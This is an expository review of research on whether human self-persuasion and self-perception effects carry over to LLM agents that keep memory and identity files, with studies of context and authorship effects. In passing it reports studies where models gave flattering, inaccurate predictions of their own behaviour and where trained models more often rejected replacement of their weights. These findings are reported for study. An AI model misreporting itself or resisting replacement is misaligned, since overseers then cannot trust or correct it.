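# Human Self-Persuasion, Self-Perception and Narrative Identity as Models for AI Agents That Read Their Own Notes

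## Agents that read their own notes, and the human research compared with them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, picks an action such as editing a file or sending a message, sees the result and picks the next action. Some of these agents are *note-reading agents*, which save text and read it again in later sessions. An agent's notes may partly describe the agent itself, including what it did, what it learned and what preferences it attributes to itself. That description can then influence what the agent does next.

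Psychologists have studied a similar loop in people since the 1950s. Arguing a side, observing one's own behavior, describing an event to a listener, keeping a journal and telling one's life story can each change the person who does it. Whether any of this applies to software is an open question. The question matters in practice because whoever sets up such an agent decides what it records and whether it may edit the file that describes it.

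### Weights, context window and session

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers usually freeze them before people start using the model. The *context window* is the stretch of text that the model can take in at one time, including instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 200,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 128,000 for GPT 5.4. A *session* is one run of the agent, from a fresh context window until the software discards that window.

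*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trained model as a function from an input *x* to an output. A function has no memory, so anything new after training has to arrive in *x*. If the weights are the same on Monday and Tuesday, Monday's session can affect Tuesday's only by changing Tuesday's input. That input consists of whatever a person or a program puts there, such as the new task, the standing instructions, the state of the files and the old notes. Monday's experiences change a person's brain, whereas the agent starts Tuesday with the same weights and without anything it worked out on Monday but did not store.

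The agent's work also persists, so a coding agent can later read the code it wrote and draw conclusions from it. The boundaries of a session can also be unclear. The agents that Wilson and colleagues ran kept one session going across many visits, and when the context window filled up, the software replaced older material with a summary. Such a summary works like a note because it stands in for an earlier stretch of work.

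### The note loop

Take a coding agent whose user is late for a release.

1. The user orders the agent to hurry. The agent changes the code and skips its tests, the small programs that check whether the code still works.
2. Before the session ends, the agent writes a note: "I prefer shipping fast to checking."
3. The surrounding software saves the note in a file outside the model.
4. The next day a new session opens. The software copies the file into the context window, or the agent looks for the file and opens it.
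5. The model reads the note together with the new task.
6. The agent acts again. This time nobody is in a hurry, and it either runs the tests or skips them.

The agent obeyed an instruction, but the file now describes a preference and leaves the instruction out. The next day, the agent cannot tell that it was following an instruction unless another record, such as a log of the conversation, preserves it.

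Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

In the first, the agent picks an action *a* based on its current input *x*, what the reading operation *R* retrieves from the memory *M*, and its current goals *g*. In the second, the operation *U* updates the memory using the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. *U* can summarise, merge and delete entries as well as add them. *M* has a time index but the weights θ do not, so the weights are frozen and any lasting change in the agent has to be in *M*. Du calls this arrangement both powerful and brittle, because the agent's decisions determine what it writes and what it writes shapes its later decisions, so one bad entry can corrupt the memory for many steps.

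There is good evidence that stored text affects how an agent later behaves. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. Every hour they wiped the context and restored the island, so that only the agent's files persisted. Afterwards these agents generally beat newcomers on four measured goals, such as building a tall tower. Deleting the entries about a technique lowered performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief raised performance. (One agent had recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, and learned otherwise only when it tried again from higher up.) The deleted entries concerned techniques and facts about the island, so the experiment leaves open whether an agent's claims about itself, such as "I prefer shipping fast to checking", affect its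 behavior as much.

### Memory files and identity files

What an agent writes in its notes depends a good deal on what its makers tell it to write. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses two kinds of file. People write the first, CLAUDE.md, which holds standing instructions such as "Run npm test before committing", one of Anthropic's examples. Claude writes the second, which Anthropic calls auto memory. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory index file, MEMORY.md, into the context. Anthropic lists four types of note for auto memory: facts about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing project matters, and pointers to outside information.

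None of the four is meant for the agent's own preferences. In Claude Code, a note from the hurried session would more likely be something like "the user confirmed skipping tests before this release", which records the outside cause.

Other arrangements leave the model more room to write about itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component for developers who build their own agents, lets the model view, create, edit, rename and delete files, with the developer's software carrying out each request. The model automatically receives an instruction to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, since its context might be lost at any moment. Those thoughts could include remarks about its own preferences.

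OpenClaw, a program that appeared in November 2025 and runs a language model as a persistent personal agent, goes further. Under its *AGENTS.md template*, the agent keeps a raw log for each day and a long-term MEMORY.md for significant events, decisions and lessons. It must document its mistakes, and every few days it adds what is worth keeping from the logs to the long-term files. In July 2026 the template also listed "thoughts" and "opinions" as material for MEMORY.md, but the later wording omits both.

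OpenClaw agents also have an *identity file*, a stored text that describes the agent's own values, character or goals and that the agent may have permission to edit. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* urges the agent to have opinions and ends with the line "As you learn who you are, update it." The agent should tell the user when it changes the file. In the hurried coding session, this instruction could lead the agent to record its behavior in that one session as a lasting trait. In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, by contrast, the user writes SOUL.md, which comes first in the system prompt (the instructions that precede any conversation), according to the company's guide *Which File Does What?*

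### What counts as a value

Suppose the coding agent adds its sentence to SOUL.md, and we want to know whether it now values speed over checking. A *value* here is a stable tendency to choose some outcomes over others across tasks. Researchers measure it by the agent's choices, not by what the agent says about itself. One skipped round of tests does not establish a value, because it is a single case and the user had in effect made the choice. A tester would need to give the agent many coding tasks with no deadline and count how often it runs the tests. That count would not show whether the tendency comes from the weights or lasts only while a file is loaded. To find out, the tester would delete the file and repeat the count.

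The values the agent states when asked, the choices it makes, and the text of its identity file can therefore differ from one another. The coding agent might tell an interviewer that it cares about careful checking, run the tests on most tasks, and still have the sentence about speed in its file.

What models say about themselves can differ widely from what they do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares declared values, taken from a questionnaire, with enacted values, taken from choices in scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve model entries, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved on nine evaluations. They also asked each to predict its own rates, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given a plain description of the situation, their predictions correlated with behaviour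 at +0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar result, +0.28. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire specifically for language models, in case the mismatch came from using questionnaires designed for humans. Self-reports still correlated at only .09 on average with human ratings of the models' behaviour.

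Unlike the other studies, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a link between what models said and what they chose. Models rated their motivation for individual tasks, and in separate sessions they chose between two tasks and carried out the one they had picked. When a model chose the same task both times, that task's rating was 12 points higher on average than the other's. The result may differ from the others because rating a concrete task is easier than estimating how often one misbehaves. Blandfort and Pawar also got better predictions (+0.22) when they asked models to compare two situations than when they asked for a rate. So a stated value cannot replace the count, but it can be some evidence of a choice, at least when the question is concrete.

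An agent's identity file can change without its behaviour changing. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world where water was scarce, and gave each a fixed original profile and a current profile it could edit. They warn that self-description, behaviour and the model's underlying preferences "need not coincide". In one run, for example, an agent named Hale revised its profile five times, eventually describing itself as "capable of self-deception", but never completed a trade. This is an anecdote from one small pilot.

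A change in the file can also alter behaviour sharply. Wilson and colleagues wrote four different SOUL.md files for agents that otherwise shared the same model and set-up, and ran them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words under one file to 261 under another, compared with 92 for the default. However, the agents could not edit the file, and their standing prompt told them to engage according to it. The researchers measured only style and choice of topic, so the result doesn't show whether the file affects values as defined above.

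Training can shift a model's choices without an identity file. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues per version. The dialogues stated only what "I" refers to, with all preferences and value judgments filtered out. Models that learned to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. This looks like the effect of a self-description, but the training changed the models' weights, whereas a note changes only what a model reads.

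### The human research, and why people compare it with the loop

Six lines of psychological research bear on the loop.

- Research on *self-persuasion* finds that people who produce arguments for a position often move towards it, even in *induced compliance* experiments, which get them to argue or act against their own view, and the theory of *cognitive dissonance* explains the shift by the discomfort of inconsistency.
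- According to *self-perception* theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out, people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour, as an observer would, and discount that behaviour when an outside cause such as an order explains it.
- In *choice blindness* experiments people often fail to notice that someone has switched the record of a choice they made, and go on to give reasons for the switched one.
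- The *saying-is-believing effect* is the tendency to remember and judge something as one described it to an audience.
- Studies of journals and other reflective writing ask what regular writing about oneself does to the writer.
- Work on *narrative identity*, a field that Dan McAdams shaped, concerns the evolving life story by which a person links past, present and expected future.

A psychologist would recognise what happens in the coding agent's note, where an act done under orders becomes an attitude that the agent later reads as a fact about itself. Builders of agents also draw comparisons with humans. OpenClaw likened MEMORY.md to "a human's long-term memory", and Cloos and colleagues split their agents' memory into records of events and general knowledge, modelled on human memory. Du likens the stored self-criticisms of an earlier agent, Reflexion, to "a post-mortem journal". *The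 Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether an AI system keeps an identity over time, cites McAdams.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes software agents built on human theories, some on cognitive dissonance and others on Bem's theory. The Bem agent summarises its own recent behaviour and then answers three questions about what kind of person it is, what kind of situation this is, and what a person like itself would do. A language model's ability to follow this procedure when a programmer spells it out is not evidence that an ordinary note-reading agent does so unprompted. However, an instruction to update a file "as you learn who you are" comes fairly close to spelling out the procedure.

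Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the loop could be tighter in agents than in people. A person can declare an intention to be different and go on exactly as before, whereas a self-description that enters every session can change the agent's next action at once. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution, which seems too strong for current systems. Tallam grants that a model's training often outweighs a shallow edit to its file, and Anthropic treats both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context that Claude may not follow. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic tells users to write a hook, a command that runs whatever the model decides. If a user sets a hook to run the tests before every commit, they will run regardless of the sentence about shipping fast.

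## What it takes for a human effect to carry over

Suppose the coding agent reads its note about preferring speed and then skips its tests more often, even with no deadline. A person who had come to think of themselves as hasty might do the same, but we can't tell from this resemblance whether the same process is at work. A developer needs to know because the fix depends on it. If the note affects the agent in the same way as any other text in its context window, the developer has to control what goes into the file. If the note affects the agent because the agent takes it as its own, labelling it as another agent's might be enough.

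### Outcome, conditions and cause

A human effect can carry over to a note-reading agent in three increasingly demanding ways.

- *Same outcome:* the agent changes in the same direction as people do.
- *Same conditions:* whatever strengthens or weakens the effect in people does so in the agent too. People discount their own behaviour as evidence when an order explains it, so a note that mentions the user's order should influence the agent less.
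- *Same cause:* the same process produces the change. For cognitive dissonance, the model would need an internal state that does the work of discomfort. Inconsistency would have to bring it about, and removing it would have to remove the change of attitude.

If only the outcome matches between humans and models, a developer can expect the effect in set-ups close to one already tested. If the conditions also match, they indicate which changes to the notes should help. If the cause matched, the developer would have reason to expect the rest of the human research to apply, including findings that nobody has tested on a model.

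Models often fail to match even the outcome of a human study. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 well-known human studies on ten models and estimated the probability that the model data and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. The average was about 0.4.

Even when a model's behavior matches the human result, the cause may differ. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matches a reference line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) ran a text version on Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony, the model conformed on 46% of trials, not far from the human figure. When strings of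 symbols replaced the lines and the structure stayed the same, the rate fell to 4%. A general tendency to give in to social pressure should have appeared with symbols too, so the model seems to have been reproducing a familiar story about lines. However, the symbols were also harder for Llama to match when no group was present, which makes the two versions less comparable.

The evidence that a human effect carries over to a model is better if the same conditions strengthen it in both, but a model that has read about an experiment has probably also read about those conditions. For example, *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that free choice affected GPT-4o's attitude change after essay writing much as it does in people. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* disputes the cause.

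To test whether an effect has the same cause in a model as in people, researchers have to intervene inside the model. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tried this with the realization effect, in which people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of shares they hold, and less once the loss is settled. The models' bets did depend on how the prompt described the loss, but larger settled losses made them bet more, the opposite of what people do. Inside one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished open from settled outcomes, even in new prompts. When they added that pattern while the model was answering, the median bet did not change at any strength tested. A model can apparently represent a distinction that psychologists care about without using it to decide. The null result is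 not conclusive, because a similar intervention barely changed how the model classified the situations when asked directly, so the method may have been too weak.

### Context effect and authorship effect

A note can influence the agent through its content, and also through the fact that it is the agent's own. The *context effect* is the change in behaviour that a text causes through its content, whoever wrote it. The *authorship effect* is the further change that occurs because the set-up presents the text as the reader's own. If *B* is the rate of some behaviour, such as skipping tests, then:

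$$\text{context effect} = B_{\text{other's note}} - B_{\text{no note}}$$

$$\text{authorship effect} = B_{\text{own note}} - B_{\text{other's note}}$$

Suppose the coding agent skips its tests on 10% of tasks when it has no note, on 40% when the sentence about speed is in another agent's file, and on 45% when the same sentence is in its own file. The context effect is then 30 percentage points and the authorship effect is 5. A tester who compared only the agent's own note with an empty file would see a 35-point difference and might attribute all of it to self-perception.

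The definition depends on whether the set-up presents a text as the agent's own, even if someone else wrote it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped memories between agents in a simulated society of fifty. When an agent kept its own persona but received another's memories, its behavior fell between that of the two agents. So an agent can act on memories it didn't write. But the agents received these memories as their own, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same content would have influenced them if it had been attributed to someone else.

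### How far text alone moves a model

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the best measure so far of how much text can change a model's answers. They asked a model a set of questions, gave it a task that filled its context window, and then asked the same questions again, all without changing its weights.

In the debate task, two models from different families argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse as unsafe. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and then took positions on 51 political questions, such as gun control. The researchers also measured behaviour by giving the model a job in which its choice of action or software tool implied a position.

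| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

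The percentages show how often positions shifted between the two rounds of questions. GPT-5's rate rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. Some shifts would happen anyway, because a model can answer differently when asked twice. But chance cannot explain all of them, because stated beliefs moved in the direction of the text, whether conservative or progressive.

The reading figures measure a context effect more cleanly, because other people wrote everything the model read. In the debates, the context also contained the model's own arguments, so an authorship effect could have contributed to the result. Subtracting the reading figures from the debate figures would not isolate that effect, because the topics differed and the debate opponent was trying to win. Geng and colleagues did not compare the same text under different authors' names.

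A typical memory file is also much shorter than a book. When the models did their own web research on the political topics, they kept short excerpts and summaries, and only 1.7% to 10.8% of their stated beliefs shifted. An agent's notes look more like those summaries. But the influence of a text may be hard to filter out. Removing up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question did not consistently reduce the shift, though this was tested on only two models and ten questions.

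All six models date from 2025. The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns stored memories, which makes it more relevant to agents. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness into the memory of agents running on eight models, then gave the agents 105 tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The agents chose worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. A stored sentence about preferring speed could therefore worsen an agent's choices without any authorship effect.

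### Evidence that authorship matters

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that the belief study lacks. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it change its answer. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

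Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the rates were nearly equal, at 33.2% and 31.3%. Seeing the answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as Gemma's own, which is an authorship effect.

Simple copying does not explain the result. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see. But all of these models are older, and they were answering factual questions within a single conversation, which is very different from acting on a self-description a week later.

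Notes may also have a weaker effect because Gemma's answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier turn, whereas a memory file usually reaches a model as text loaded by the software. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found across ten models that placing a model's output in its own earlier turn made it judge that output more leniently, while telling it that it was the author had little effect. Many models may not even distinguish their own messages from those of others. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models who had written the preceding message, and by its criterion only seven recognised their own. A tester who finds no authorship effect should therefore check whether the model identified the text as its own.

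### Imitation of people and of published experiments

Language models learn from text by and about people, who generally try to live up to what they have said about themselves. A model may act in line with its notes because it imitates that behavior. People also feel more bound by their own words than by a stranger's, so imitation would lead the model to follow notes labeled as its own more closely than notes labeled as another agent's. A tester therefore cannot rule out imitation by comparing the two labels. The tester could also ask the model to predict what a person who had written the note would do. If those predictions tracked the agent's own choices across many variations, imitation would be enough to explain the choices.

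The training data also contain accounts of the experiments and their results. If a model is recalling these accounts, the effect should be strong when the materials resemble the textbook version and weak when they are new. An effect caused by authorship should still appear with new materials.

Researchers have worried about this from the start. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 gave human-like answers to all 12 problems, many of them from famous experiments, but small modifications changed its answers drastically. When told that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, it gave a 20% probability that a cab involved in an accident was black. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) altered details in three of its four experiments as a precaution.

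Bose tested for recall more systematically, running each experiment with and without the experiment's name in the prompt, and with both textbook and invented materials. In the Asch task, GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the name was left out, but when it was included, the model conformed on 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines and 39.2% with invented symbols. It would state the correct answer and then give the group's answer instead.

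The framing task gave a different pattern. People prefer a sure option when choosing between gains, but prefer a gamble when choosing between losses. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost none of this effect until the prompt named the experiment, and then showed it more strongly with invented scenarios than with the textbook one. If the model were recalling the textbook numbers, the effect should have been stronger with the textbook scenario. The model might instead have learned what framing experiments in general are supposed to show. If so, new materials would not remove the problem. Bose tested only this model, except on the Asch task, and used a single scenario for each version of the framing task.

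Other evidence suggests that recognition matters less. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased two experiments or removed the names in them, the models' measured agreement with humans fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. When asked to identify one moral-judgment study, DeepSeek V3.2 named its source every time and GPT-OSS-120B only 5% of the time, yet both reproduced its result almost perfectly. Both usually identified an experiment that used an economic game about trust, but neither behaved like the human players.

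These findings are compatible with Bose's, because Liu and colleagues left the structure of each task intact, and a model could follow a familiar structure without being able to name its source. Their result shows that a model's recognition of an experiment doesn't prove that recognition caused the result. A model that can't name the experiment may still have learned the answer. Changing the content of the task is therefore a better check than asking the model whether it recognizes the experiment.

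A tester can also change the meaning while keeping the wording nearly the same. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) and found notable differences between human and model answers, even for Centaur, a model trained on human responses from psychology experiments.

### Compliance with the prompt

An agent may also follow its note because it takes the note as an instruction. "I prefer shipping fast to checking" is phrased as a description, but it can work like an instruction in a file that opens every session. Dabas and colleagues found that the preferences they stored acted inside the models along the same direction as explicit instructions about how to behave. This is consistent with the models complying with the preferences as instructions, although two texts can push a model in the same direction without the model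 treating both as instructions.

If the agent is complying with the prompt, its behaviour should follow hints about what the prompt's writer wants. To separate compliance from an authorship effect, a tester could label the same note as the agent's own or as another agent's, and try both labels under a prompt that encourages consistency and under one that encourages a fresh judgment. An authorship effect should make the agent behave differently under the two labels with either prompt. If the difference appears only with the prompt that encourages consistency, compliance is the better explanation.

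Bose's conformity result can also be read this way, because naming a conformity experiment comes close to asking the model to conform. Bose proposes giving a task the wrong experiment's name to see whether the model follows the name or the task, but has not yet run that test.

Features of the prompt that carry no meaning can also have large effects. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models. In most of them, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols that marked the answer options shifted responses more than paraphrasing the persona or the question. For a substantial share of questions, such changes explained more variation than assigning the model a different persona. Larger models may be steadier. Still, a 5-point authorship effect like the one imagined above would mean little if it came from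 a single pair of prompts and had not been repeated with several wordings.

### Why human findings are still useful

Despite the many rival explanations, the human research is useful for studying agents because it suggests which variables to manipulate, even when the cause in the model is different. Self-perception theory, for instance, suggests varying whether a note records the order behind an action. If adding "the user told me to hurry" makes the coding agent run its tests again, the developer can use that result whatever the mechanism is.

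Kumaran and colleagues, for example, took their design from studies of how people change their minds, and compared the model's behaviour with the human tendency to favour one's own past choices. Unlike researchers studying people, they could measure the model's confidence in its first answer and have it decide again with no memory of that answer.

Some variables drawn from psychology will have no effect in models. People often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, but Bose found practically no such effect in GPT-OSS-120B under any condition. A list drawn from psychology will also omit some variables that matter for models. For example, no theory of human attitudes would have led anyone to test whether a model reads its words in its own earlier turn or in a loaded file.

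## Testing whether arguing for a position changes the writer's view

Suppose a user asks the coding agent to write the case for deleting most of a project's tests, because a colleague will argue for keeping them. The agent writes a page of arguments and saves it with its notes. A week later, in a new session, someone asks the agent whether the project needs those tests.

People who argue for a position could move towards it through self-persuasion, because their own arguments convince them, or through cognitive dissonance, because they are uncomfortable being inconsistent. A developer would respond differently to each. If an agent's own arguments persuade it, the problem is the page of arguments it saved. If discomfort causes the change, it should matter whether the agent was free to refuse the task.

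### Self-persuasion and cognitive dissonance

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King asked male students to give short talks in groups of three. Each student spoke on one topic, working from an outline that favoured one side, and listened to the other two talks. On two of the three topics, the students who gave the talk changed their opinions more than the students who heard it. Janis and King suggested that speakers were persuaded by reasons they improvised, or by satisfaction with how well they spoke. Because the listeners heard the arguments too, the difference between speakers and listeners shows roughly how much self-persuasion adds to the effect of the arguments themselves.

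Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the best-known experiment on induced compliance in 1959. Students spent an hour on deliberately boring tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among the 20 students who had told nobody anything, −0.05 among the 20 paid $20, and +1.35 among the 20 paid $1.

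Self-persuasion does not easily explain why the smaller payment changed attitudes more, because raters who judged recordings of the conversations found no sign that the one-dollar students had argued more convincingly. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the difference. It holds that acting against an attitude creates an unpleasant conflict. The person cannot undo the act, so they relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so it left little conflict to relieve.

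Later researchers mostly replaced the payment with a choice. They asked people to write an essay against their own view, and either reminded them that they could refuse or simply told them to write it. An order excuses the essay just as $20 excuses the lie, so dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will change more when the writer feels free to refuse. For decades experiments seemed to confirm this. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of such experiments at *d* = 0.81. (*d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

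### The replication in 39 laboratories

Many of the older experiments were tiny. Vaidis and colleagues repeated a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had ten students in each group and an implausibly large effect (*d* = 2.40). For the new version, they recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries.

In most laboratories the students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments on both sides. The committee supposedly had enough arguments against the increase, so the students had to write only in favour, in three short paragraphs and at most five minutes. The experimenter told some students to go ahead, but reminded others that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for a future committee. In 37 laboratories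 the students had stated their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each student's opinion changed.

| What the students wrote | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in support for the policy (1–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| For the policy, after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| For the policy, after an instruction | 4.44 | +0.97 |
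| On other topics, after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | +0.47 |

Writing in favour of the policy made students more favourable to it than writing about something else did (*d* = 0.31 for the change in attitude). Free choice made no detectable difference (*d* = 0.02, 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11). The experiment was large enough to detect a small effect, so free choice probably increased the change in this setting by no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, if at all.

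The effect of the essay is also small in absolute terms. Students who wrote about other topics became about half a point more favourable too, so arguing for the policy added only about half a point. Even the students who had freely argued for the policy still opposed it afterwards, rating it 2.60 out of 9.

Researchers in this field have traditionally dropped participants who refuse to write the essay or who argue for their own side instead. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to do this, so dropping them leaves people who are easier to persuade. More of them may also drop out when they are allowed to refuse. Vaidis and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis. When they repeated it without those who had not followed the instructions, choice still made no difference.

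The design can't show whether the students persuaded themselves or merely thought about some arguments. No group read another student's case for the fee increase, so the study had no equivalent of Janis and King's listeners. The half-point could include both a context effect and an effect of being the author.

### The dispute over perceived choice

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the instructed students did not feel coerced. The students' average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the nine-point scale, so they may have felt responsible enough for the essay to feel dissonance too. In that case, the experiment compared two groups with dissonance.

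Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, tried to get around the problem by grouping the students by how free they said they had felt instead of by which instruction they had received. Among students who had written for the policy, only those who reported high freedom became more favourable to it, as the theory predicts.

The replicators answered both criticisms. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, compared the students' ratings with those in earlier studies. The instructed students had felt freer than usual, but in nine of the earlier studies the corresponding group had felt freer still, and those researchers had interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. The reanalysis was exploratory and rests on a correlation. Students who feel strongly about tuition fees may both feel less free while arguing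 for them and be harder to persuade. Among students who had written about other topics, those who felt freer changed their views less, which dissonance theory does not explain.

The experiment gives another reason to doubt that feeling free causes attitude change. Reminding students that they could refuse raised their sense of freedom by two points on average, but their attitudes did not change more than those of the instructed students, as they should have if attitude change rose steadily with the sense of freedom. Feeling free could still have an effect if only a very strong sense of coercion prevents the change, because few of the instructed students would have felt that coerced.

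Sleegers and colleagues also reviewed about a hundred earlier studies of this kind. The median study had 13.5 people per group, but detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86. None of the studies had registered its analysis in advance. If researchers published only the experiments that worked, we would expect to see large effects from such small groups. The replicators stress that this doesn't refute dissonance theory, since they tested only one of its standard procedures. But a developer can't treat the choice effect as an established human tendency that an agent might share.

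### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

*Kernels of Selfhood* reports a version of the experiment on GPT-4o. The first of its two studies was run through the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off. GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution. The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked it to set the essay aside, give its "true perceptions", and answer four questions about Putin on seven-point scales.

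Compared with the statistics essays, the favourable essays it wrote raised its ratings by *d* = 2.16 and the hostile ones lowered them by *d* = 1.80.

The second study had 900 runs, 150 in each of six conditions, and also varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half of the runs, the researchers told it that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that they already had plenty of one kind and needed the other. In the other half, they ordered it to write a particular essay. The table shows average ratings in standard deviations from the average over the whole study.

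| Essay | Ordered | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Statistics | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o rated Putin more favorably after writing a positive essay about him than after writing a negative one. The gap was 2.32 standard deviations when the model was nominally free to choose which essay to write, and 1.76 when it was told which to write. About three-quarters of the effect was therefore present without the choice.

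The choice effect was large for the favourable essays (*d* = 0.98) and small for the hostile ones (*d* = 0.25). The effect for the hostile essays was not statistically significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical answers, excluding its verbal ones. They attribute the difference to the choice wording slightly raising ratings of Putin in general, which would exaggerate the effect of the favourable essays and hide part of the effect of the hostile ones. But this means that the choice wording affected ratings for some reason other than consistency with an essay.

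A better essay might persuade its author more, so the researchers checked whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose. They had Claude 3.5 score all 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for those scores did not noticeably reduce the choice effect.

*Kernels of Selfhood* describes the effects as far larger than any found in people, but *d* is misleading here. The standard deviation in a human experiment reflects how much people disagree with one another, whereas here it reflects how much a single model's answers vary from run to run. A model whose answers barely vary will produce a huge *d* from a modest change in its ratings.

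It is also unclear whether GPT-4o ever argued against its own view, as induced compliance requires. Unless its view of Putin was exactly neutral, one of the two essays leaned the same way as that view, yet both essays shifted its ratings. People can also become more convinced by writing in favour of what they already believe, which is why Vaidis and colleagues gave their comparison group a neutral topic. When writers argue for a view they already hold, they have no conflict to resolve, so a change in their view suggests self-persuasion or an effect of the text itself.

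### The objection and the reply

The researchers who ran the GPT-4o studies anticipated the most obvious alternative explanation, that having the essay in its context influenced the model's later answers. They accepted that this might explain part of the result, including the large shift when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay, but argued that it could not explain why choice made a difference.

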